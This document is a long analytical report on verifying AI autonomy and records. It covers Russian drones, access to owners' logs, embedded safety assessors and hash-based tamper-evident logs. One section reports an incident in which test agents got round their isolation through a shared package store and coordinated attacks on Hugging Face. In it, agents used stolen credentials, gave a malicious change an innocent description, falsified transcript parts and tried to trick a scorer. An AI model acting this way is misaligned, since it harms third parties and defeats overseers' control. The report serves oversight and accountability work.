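The drone's flight is almost no evidence of autonomy. It hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and a drone on a preset route could have done the same. The case for autonomy rests on what the drone carried, and there is no public evidence that it picked one object over another. Such evidence might eventually come from Zaporizhzhia, where people have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A tank's appearance wouldn't affect a drone flying to coordinates, so if Molniyas began to miss covered tanks while still hitting uncovered ones, that would be a good sign that the software was choosing the targets.

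Even if the investigators are right about everything, people could still disagree about how much the machine decided. Somebody in the Russian army chose the petrol station. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it and nobody confirmed the choice. The ordinary definition of autonomous targeting doesn't settle which description is right. It would help to know what the program does when it reaches the station and detects no tank. If it dives at the coordinates anyway, the drone is close to a preset weapon with better aim, whereas if it flies on and looks for a tank elsewhere, it is searching for targets in the full sense.

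Other outlets dropped some of the caution when they retold the story. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Tom's Hardware and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both quote her judgement without the condition. Ruberry (2026) states the conclusion without qualification in the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

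Still, the conclusion fits what was happening around the city. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones there since May. Meduza notes that Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before the 6 July attack, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. UNIAN's *Плохой знак* relays a report by Beskrestnov that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. On 3 July he announced that Russia was using this version en masse in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). These reports make an autonomous strike on 6 July more plausible, but they are not fully independent evidence, because Beskrestnov was also judging by a camera, a computer and a missing antenna. If those signs are misleading, they misled him too.

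### The same computer in three other weapons

Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin in three other kinds of Russian weapon, but the evidence for autonomous targeting is weaker for each than for the Molniya.

The V2U drone comes closest to a clear case of a machine choosing the target. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region, and Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself. It carries an Nvidia Jetson computer and a 128-gigabyte drive with terrain images. But it also has a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes as a two-way link. Long War Journal adds that a pilot can use the mobile network to fly the drone by hand. The V2U may well be able to choose targets, but that doesn't show whether the drone or a person chose the target in any particular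 strike.

An attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether software or a person chose the target. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, and decided to attack them. The drones first formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. If that is how they kept formation, software was probably doing at least some of the flying, but a person watching the video could still have picked the vehicles. Long War Journal gives two possible explanations if the drones did choose. Their software might be unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or somebody might have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. Accepting either explanation would first require ruling out that a pilot chose the targets.

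An MS001, a new version of the Shahed drone, came down in the Sumy region in June 2025 with an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer on board. Accounts of what it could do varied widely. Ukrainian military intelligence spoke of "potential AI capabilities" (Litnarovych, *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*). Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reported that it could recognise and strike predefined targets. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov made a much stronger claim, that it "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" (quoted by OODA Loop).

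The published parts support only the more modest descriptions. The MS001 had a radio modem, a subsystem for sending video, telemetry or group commands, and an encoder that turned the camera's picture into high-definition video, which suggests that someone was meant to watch it. Gwara Media reports that experts thought a ground station could control the drone. All of this equipment would make sense if a pilot picked the target on the video and let the Jetson guide the final dive.

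The published evidence on the S-71M, an air-launched cruise missile, is mainly the computer found in it. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Later accounts overstated the find. The agency had listed 35 components from samples of Russian weapons, including a Chinese camera that it attributed to the Geran-4 drone. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) put all 35 components in the missile. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* then described how the Jetson might recognise images from that camera and help guide the missile at the end of its flight. The missile may have a camera, but the agency's statement does not establish that. Even in the Tom's Hardware account,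 the computer would assist guidance, and a person could have chosen the target before launch.

### Claims made without a wreck

The best-known earlier case had much less public evidence. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. This wording leaves it unclear whether the drone or a person chose the targets. "Hunted down" suggests that the drone searched for the soldiers itself, but "remotely engaged" would naturally describe a pilot attacking from a distance.

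According to Kallenborn, Ismael Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way in Libya but acknowledged that Turkish systems can field the technology. A wreck with readable code could have confirmed that the ability existed, which was hardly in dispute. To settle whether it was used, investigators would have needed evidence from the flight, such as a recording of radio traffic or the drone's own log.

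The Chasiv Yar claim rests on testimony from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. A developer may know things that wreckage wouldn't reveal, but may also have commercial reasons to advertise what Ukrainian drones can do. Small Wars Journal warns that such cases are hard to check afterwards, because a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video.

### Putting odds on the answer

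The clues are rarely conclusive, so an analyst can express their combined weight as odds. After seeing a clue, the analyst applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the previous odds by the clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the clue turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the analyst studying the Tern, the hypothetical drone from the start, thinks that one strike in ten is autonomous, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9. A recovered Tern has no receiver, and this is 4 times as common among autonomous Terns as among the others. Its code lists target types, which is 20 times as common. Then

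posterior odds = 1/9 × 4 × 20 = 80/9 ≈ 8.9

The odds are now about 8.9 to 1 that the strike was autonomous, a probability of 90 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the analyst had thought that only one strike in a hundred was autonomous, the same two clues would have led to odds of 80 to 99, or a probability of about 45 percent. The analyst could sensibly start from higher odds in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, after two months of reported tests, than on a quiet part of the front.

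The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent. Among autonomous Terns, those without receivers must be as likely as the rest to have the list of targets, and the same must hold among the other Terns. Suppose this is true of 1,000 Terns, of which 100 are autonomous. Eighty percent of the autonomous ones lack a receiver and 80 percent have the list, so 64 have both features. Of the other 900, 20 percent lack a receiver, which is 180 drones, and 4 percent have the list. Independence means that 4 percent of those 180 also have the list, or about 7.2. The ratio of 64 to 7.2 is again 8.9 to 1.

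Now suppose the recognition program is unfinished. Engineers have installed it on a batch of Terns without receivers, which they send to preset coordinates while they keep working on the program. The 36 non-autonomous Terns that have the list all belong to this batch, so none of them has a receiver. The two clues' separate likelihood ratios are still 4 and 20, but 64 autonomous Terns and 36 non-autonomous ones now match both clues. The probability that the strike was autonomous therefore falls from 90 to 64 percent.

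Nobody outside Russia is likely to know the real figures for the Molniya, but the same caution applies to the evidence from Zaporizhzhia. A drone without an antenna will be silent on the radio, so the silence and the missing antenna should count as one clue. Identical code in several drones from one batch is good evidence about the batch, but it counts as only one observation of how the program works. The public also learned about the code and the missing antennas from Ukrainian officials and experts, so a mistake or bias of theirs could affect both pieces of evidence.

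### Attacks on computer networks

The same question arises in attacks on computer networks, where the defender has no wreckage to examine. The possible explanations closely match the four for a drone strike: a person is typing the commands, a fixed program is running through a list, an AI model is proposing each step for a person to approve, or an AI agent is deciding for itself.

Speed rules out a person at a keyboard but not a fixed program, just as large numbers of drones do not rule out preset routes. A better clue is a sensible response to something nobody could have planned for, such as working around an unusual error message within a second. A fixed program could not do that, and a person could hardly do it so fast. If the response takes a minute, a person may have approved it, and the defender cannot tell from the traffic whether one did.

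Records from the attacker's side make it much easier to tell whether a machine or a person chose the target. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators could use the transcripts to follow what OpenAI's agents read and did. A defender with only the traces on its own machines may be able to show that software carried out an attack, but not that software chose the victim.

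## Getting access to the owner's logs

The transcripts in the Hugging Face case belonged to OpenAI, and the outside investigators could read them only because the company gave them access. An owner's logs are often the best evidence of what a system did and who made the decisions. An opponent can recover a drone that comes down behind enemy lines, but an outsider usually has to negotiate for logs.

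### What the logs contain

A full log of one flight by the hypothetical Tern would include the software version, the orders loaded before launch, the drone's position, the state of its radio link, every command it received and every object its recognition program detected. This log would show whether a strike was preset, confirmed or autonomous. For a preset strike, the orders would contain the target's coordinates. For a confirmed strike, the log would show a pilot's command shortly before the dive. For an autonomous strike, it would show that the program detected a truck and the drone then dived, with no command in between.

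The log would also include flights that the defenders never noticed, such as one in which a Tern searched for an hour, found no truck and crashed in a forest. An analyst needs those flights as well as the hits to calculate a success rate.

But the owner may not have the whole log. For flights without a radio link, which are the most likely to be autonomous, it may have only the orders, the launch record and a copy of the software.

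Logs are easier to get for AI agents, because agents usually run on computers that keep a record of each step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides this record into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including its instructions and tools. The execution is a loop in which the model reasons, takes an action and reads the result, sometimes thousands of times. The outputs are the final answer and the grade it gets.

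Most published results from tests of agents give only the score, and Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which the log contradicted it. Some agents in hacking contests had found the answers on blogs. On some other tests, errors in using tools caused at least half of the failures, so a low score did not necessarily mean that the model lacked the ability. The score can also hide danger, since an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

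They also examined logs from a test in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. One measure counts only the tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the agents' ability by nearly 50 percent.

In real use there is often no grade, and an observer has to guess what the system was trying to do. Transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face suggested that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many of them were already confident that their own task was impossible. Without the transcripts, an observer could have taken the attack for an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

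### What to ask for

An investigator who can negotiate with an owner should ask for at least the following:

- A promise to preserve everything, before any other discussion, because owners routinely delete records and repair systems after an incident.
- The complete record of each run or flight, including the instructions. An analyst who doesn't know the rules an agent was working under cannot tell whether it broke them.
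- Version identifiers for the model or weapon software, and for the scaffolding, which is the software and tools built around an AI model. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding a missing tool frequently improves results by more than 10 percent, so an apparent gain may come from the tools.
- Failures as well as successes, including runs in which nothing much happened. They supply the exposure, and a failed attempt may be the only sign that a system tried something dangerous.
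- The rule by which the owner selected the records.
- Interviews with the people who ran the system, who know what the entries mean and what is missing.
- The ability to run the same version again. One success may be luck, and only a rerun lets the investigator change one condition and see what happens.

The research organisation METR supplied two of the three Hugging Face investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and what safeguards were active.

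The amount of access an investigator needs depends on the claim. A few well-documented transcripts can prove that an agent can break into a server. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that, for rare dangerous acts such as deleting a database, an analyst can check each suspected case by hand and should worry mainly about the cases the search missed. To show that the ability has improved, the investigator needs most of the list for both the old and new versions.

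### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July 2026, sixteen days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face.

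The agreement set out seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, and it also set which dates the investigation would cover.

Those dates matter for judging whether the agents had gained an ability. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, though they cautioned that this was hard to judge. But OpenAI said elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the agreed period began. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did in July, but not when agents first became able to do it or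 how much they had improved.

The investigators had planned one two-day visit but made three. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts. On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, OpenAI explained that its staff had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. The investigators noted in their second draft that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300.

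A sample chosen for signs of an intrusion can show how the agents broke in, but not how many could have joined but didn't. The larger sample showed that of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. The third visit also showed that "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to many of the others.

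The second main source was a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries came to just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing small pieces, and agents had falsified small parts of some.

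Other items on the list of requests were unavailable. OpenAI had shut down the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so nobody could run it again. An earlier message board was gone because OpenAI had replaced the package store on 6 July, before the main attack began. The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

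### Letting AI read the transcripts

The three investigators could not have read this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (the words or pieces of words that AI models process). A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. If each investigator had read for twelve hours a day, together they would have read about four million tokens, perhaps a single transcript.

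They therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that it was worth about $400,000, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Without this help, the larger set of transcripts would have been of little use.

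The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. The readers also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly.

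Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was chosen to read the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying, but said they might have missed it if it had. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its transcripts.

### Objections to the terms

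OpenAI used its right to redact the published account. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which would have been relevant to explaining where the behaviour came from.

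A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like the NTSB's, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that legislators consider making it compulsory after serious incidents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the reliance on AI readers and concluded that the result was "not exactly a complete study."

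Wijk and colleagues had conceded much of this in the report. They wrote that they depend on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They also argued that OpenAI had been forthcoming with data and that the exercise set an excellent precedent.

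The objection to the scope seems stronger than the objection to the AI readers, because more careful reading could not have made up for the missing months. Any investigator would need AI to read this much text, and better models and more time for checking should reduce the errors.

### Assessors who stay

An investigator who arrives after an incident depends on what the owner has kept, whereas assessors already working inside the company can follow a system as it changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit such assessors in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

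| Assessor | Task and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment; six staff have company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward; METR can test saved versions of the model and read training records | Initially one training run |
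| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls; six staff for four months | OpenAI approves the employees they interview and can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

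Anthropic gives some outside evaluators more freedom to publish than others. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, needs approval before it can publish.

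Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

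Critics compared OpenAI's terms with a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly retreating from the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

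The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four agreements but noted that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The agreements are also a poor fit for verifying capability gains, because they mostly concern what models are inclined to do and whether OpenAI would notice them doing it. OpenAI's list of what assessors can access, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and monitoring systems but does not mention records of customers' use. Anthropic explicitly excludes customer data. Embedded assessors can therefore study how a model is used inside the company, but they still depend on what the companies publish about its use elsewhere.

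Reviewers with inside access can still correct a company's public account. In a separate study, METR examined about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed its staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. After reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, so outsiders learned little about the size of the understatement.

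### Why owners refuse, and what might persuade them

Anthropic says some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in METR's study by saying that details of what was driving the speedup could give others "a road map" for going faster. Reuters reports that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an assessor needs to judge a model's risks. Removing every secret from the logs could therefore remove much of the evidence.

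Owners also worry about an assessor's security. METR (2026) disclosed that a key to a partner company's models had been stolen from a researcher's personal cloud machine. METR noticed because use of the models rose sharply. It found no damage beyond the one key and tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems, but a cautious company could reasonably cite the case when refusing to let logs leave the company's systems.

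Armed forces have even more to lose from sharing logs. A log of successful Tern flights would reveal routes and launch sites, and a log of failures could be worse, because the enemy could learn which trucks the software doesn't recognise. Armed forces would probably resist sharing complete logs as firmly as Altmann expects them to resist software inspections.

Releasing logs after a delay helps protect secrets that go out of date. Russia modifies the Geran so often that a year-old flight log would reveal little about the drones now in production. It would also come too late to help Ukrainian specialists develop a countermeasure. Delayed logs are therefore better for checking whether a party kept a past promise than for warning of a new ability.

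Aggregation means publishing totals or general findings in place of individual records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then published one report on all four. Totals are less useful if they combine different versions or conditions, because a real improvement in one version can disappear in the average.

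When assessors read the logs on site, the owner keeps control of any copies, though the assessors still leave with what they have learned. They also depend on the owner's computers, and at OpenAI they depended on the company's AI model too.

These methods would work best together. An inspector could visit the owner's base to read the logs of all the spring and autumn Tern flights, then six months later publish only the numbers of flights and hits, sorted by season, software version and type of terrain. The other side would learn how much the success rate had risen for each version without learning where any drone had flown. It would have to trust the inspector's count, though, and during a war neither army has much reason to let an inspector in.

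## Checking that records are genuine and complete

Suppose the inspector has all the Tern flight logs that the owner was willing to hand over. One entry describes a confirmed strike on 4 October, in which a pilot approved a fuel truck as the target at 14:03. Somebody may have edited this entry, or created it weeks later. Even if nobody changed it, it may be false because no pilot approved the target. The Terns may also have made flights that are missing from the logs.

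Each of these possibilities needs its own check. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, uses "authentication" partly to mean assurance that data came from the specified equipment in the designated period and that nobody altered it afterwards. A log could meet these conditions and still be missing half the flights. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows financial auditors' long-standing distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record includes every event).

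### Sealing a record with a hash

The usual way to detect an edited file is with a hash, a short code that a standard program computes from the file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version become a string of 64 characters. Anyone who runs the program on the same text gets the same string, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as computationally infeasible to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. The owner of a secret log can therefore give an inspector its hash today and the log itself next year. If the log then produces a different hash, it has been changed.

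Mittelsteadt also proposes hashing a weapon's software at an inspection, so that a later inspector could tell whether the owner had loaded another version. A device on the weapon could compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it. This would show observers when the software changed, but not whether the new version was better.

Researchers have found serious flaws in some earlier hash functions, but Mittelsteadt thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could break the best current ones. A more practical danger is that an enemy could work out the contents of a short, predictable record by hashing every plausible version until one matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

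### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes a verification scheme based on hashes. The scheme is meant for a treaty that would ban autonomous targeting but still let people attack with remotely controlled weapons. A state accused of breaking the treaty would need to prove that a person had ordered a particular attack. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with a few additions.

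The process starts at the control station, where a recorder that Altmann calls a "black box" stores everything the operator sees, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. They could carry these codes in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The recording runs from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the order to attack. The armed force keeps the recorder, so no outsider sees the video while it could still affect the fighting.

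A second device, the "glass box", has hardware and software that anyone may study. It stores the hash of the recording and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".

The weapon also has a black box and a glass box. When it fires, its glass box stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The control station then sends its identifier to the weapon's glass box, which keeps a copy as evidence that the two were in contact, although strictly the copy only shows contact just after the attack. The time of the order must be earlier than the time of firing, or the order could not have caused the weapon to fire.

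Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically to download the contents of the glass boxes and check that the boxes work and are properly installed. Altmann says they could also download the identifiers remotely from a national server. Months later, the treaty body picks an attack, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the original recordings. It hashes the recordings again and compares the results with the hashes it already holds.

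Here is an invented engagement by a drone that fires a missile and flies home. The hashes are also invented and are shortened to four characters.

| Time on 4 October | Event | Glass box entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.0 | Operator marks a truck on the screen | None |
| 14:03:19.2 | Operator orders the drone to fire | Control station: time of order |
| 14:03:19.9 | Missile leaves the drone | Drone: time of firing |
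| 14:03:24.0 | Both recordings end | Control station: 7c1e; drone: b40f |
| 14:03:24.5 | Control station sends its identifier | Drone: copy of 7c1e and 14:03:19.2 |

Inspectors download these entries on 20 October. In March the treaty body asks for both recordings and computes their hashes, which are 7c1e and b40f. These match the downloaded entries, so the recordings are the ones that the glass boxes sealed. The order came 0.7 seconds before the missile left.

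Now suppose the control station's recording contained the line "target selected by: program", and an officer changed "program" to "operator" before handing it over in March. The treaty body would get a different hash, say e93a. Changing the glass box to match would not hide the edit, because inspectors have held the original hash, 7c1e, since October.

The mismatch would not show which line had changed or what it originally said. A failing disk could produce the same result, so an honest state would want backup copies. In Zhao's method, a lost record can make the question impossible to answer, and the loss counts as a separate record-keeping fault. That is fair to a careless owner, but if a treaty did not penalize lost records, a dishonest owner would have a reason to lose unfavorable ones.

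The hash alone proves only that the recording existed by 20 October, when the inspectors collected the hash. The earlier date depends on the glass box's clock. The clocks at both ends also have to agree closely, because a one-second difference could make an honest engagement like this one look as though the drone had fired first. To rule out the reuse of an old recording, the treaty body could publish a new random number every day for the control station to include.

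Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who broke into the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This seems slightly too optimistic, because each identifier contains a time, so a thief would learn how many attacks the weapons had made and when. The same information would be useful to the treaty body, because outside analysts usually lack a count of attacks.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

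A Tern explodes when it attacks, so it can't bring a glass box home as the drone in the example does. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. Altmann says the detailed rules still need to be worked out.

This version is weaker because the two hashes no longer come from separate places and nothing covers the seconds after the last transmission. If a pilot confirms a truck and jamming cuts the link before the Tern has sent its data, a permitted attack leaves only half a record. An autonomous attack that the owner wanted to pass off as a confirmed one might leave the same half. Inspectors therefore could not treat every missing half as a violation, and there might be a great many of them near a front line with heavy jamming.

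### What the operator decided

Even a complete pair of recordings cannot prove that the person at the controls made the decision. The video may show a hand pressing a button after a program had found the truck, marked it and asked for approval. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

Gubrud and Altmann had noticed the same gap in a US Defense Department directive, which treats the "selection" of a target by a human operator as the dividing line. The directive does not specify whether the operator has to move a cursor onto the target or can just say "Go" when the screen shows only one. They would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's recognition of it.

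The recordings would at least let a reviewer see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it. If an operator approved all 300 suggestions, each in under a second, it would be hard to believe that the operator was choosing the targets. The evidence is less clear for slower, more selective operators. Zhao argues that no record of an approval shows what the approver understood.

It also matters which device recorded the approval. In an example Zhao constructed, an office AI agent emails a document to an outside press address. The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission covering that email. The confirmation shows only that something happened in the agent's interface. By the same reasoning, the recorder at a control station should take the operator's key and button presses directly from the controls,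 because an approval that reaches it through the targeting software is much weaker evidence.

### Attacks that left no record

It is harder to show that the records include every attack. If an armed force hands over sealed recordings of 200 attacks, each with a human order, and every hash matches, it may still have made another attack, an autonomous one by a drone whose recorder never ran. The 200 recordings would be identical either way, so nobody could tell from them alone whether that attack happened.

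Zhao turns this argument into a formal proof for AI agents. No sound rule can confirm that every action had approval if an unapproved action could have happened without changing the independent records. Signatures and hashes on the audited party's own log make no difference. Refuting the claim is much easier, because one genuine action with no approval is enough, provided that the log of approvals is complete.

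Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is better protected than a log the owner writes alone, because the weapon's glass box should record a firing even if the control station has no record of it. They would also require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. The scheme still depends on every weapon being registered and every box working. Altmann writes that no one has yet systematically studied the possibilities for cheating or the countermeasures.

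### Numbered entries and hash trees

A simple precaution is to number the entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, combines numbering with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Deleting entry 31 leaves a gap between 30 and 32, and editing it changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 32. The owner can erase the secret contents of old entries but keep their hashes, so the chain can still be verified and the number of entries stays the same.

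The chain does not show whether entries have been removed from its end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens genetic designs made by AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If a log has 50 entries and the last three are deleted, the other 47 still pass every test. An owner who controls the whole log can also rewrite it and recompute all the hashes. The inspector can detect either change only by getting the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the owner's control. Regular downloads from the glass boxes would provide both, so only entries added since the last download could be changed or removed undetected.

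A hash tree lets an inspector check one record without seeing the rest. Suppose an owner has seven attack records. It hashes each of them, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps combining until a single hash is left, called the root. To prove that record 4 belongs to the log, the owner hands over the record and three hashes: one for record 3, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 7. The inspector hashes record 4, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and should arrive at the root.

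The tree can also show that nobody has changed earlier records. If the treaty body received a root covering records 1 to 4 in June and a root covering all seven in July, the owner needs to supply only the hash for records 5 to 7. The treaty body can then combine that hash with the June root, and the result should match the July root.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the best-known use of these trees, public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The proofs stay short even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

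But the keeper of a hash tree could show different versions of it to different people. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Two governments that receive roots from the same armed force should therefore compare them. A tree also contains only the records that somebody put into it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

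### Records from outside the owner's control

To find what is missing from the owner's log, an inspector needs a record that the owner does not write. One approach is to put a protected recorder on the owner's equipment. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes work at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on making such a recorder acceptable to two parties who each expect the other to cheat. The inspector fears that the owner will forge the data, while the owner may worry that the recorder collects more than agreed.

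An open design like the glass box's should reassure the owner. The inspector also has to know that the installed box matches the design. To check this, the inspector could ask for several boxes, install one at random and take another apart.

Even a perfect box can seal only the information that reaches it. Gubrud and Altmann allow the box on the weapon to detect a firing itself, rely on a signal from the weapon, or do both. Having the box detect the firing itself is much safer, because the weapon's software is part of what the inspector is trying to check.

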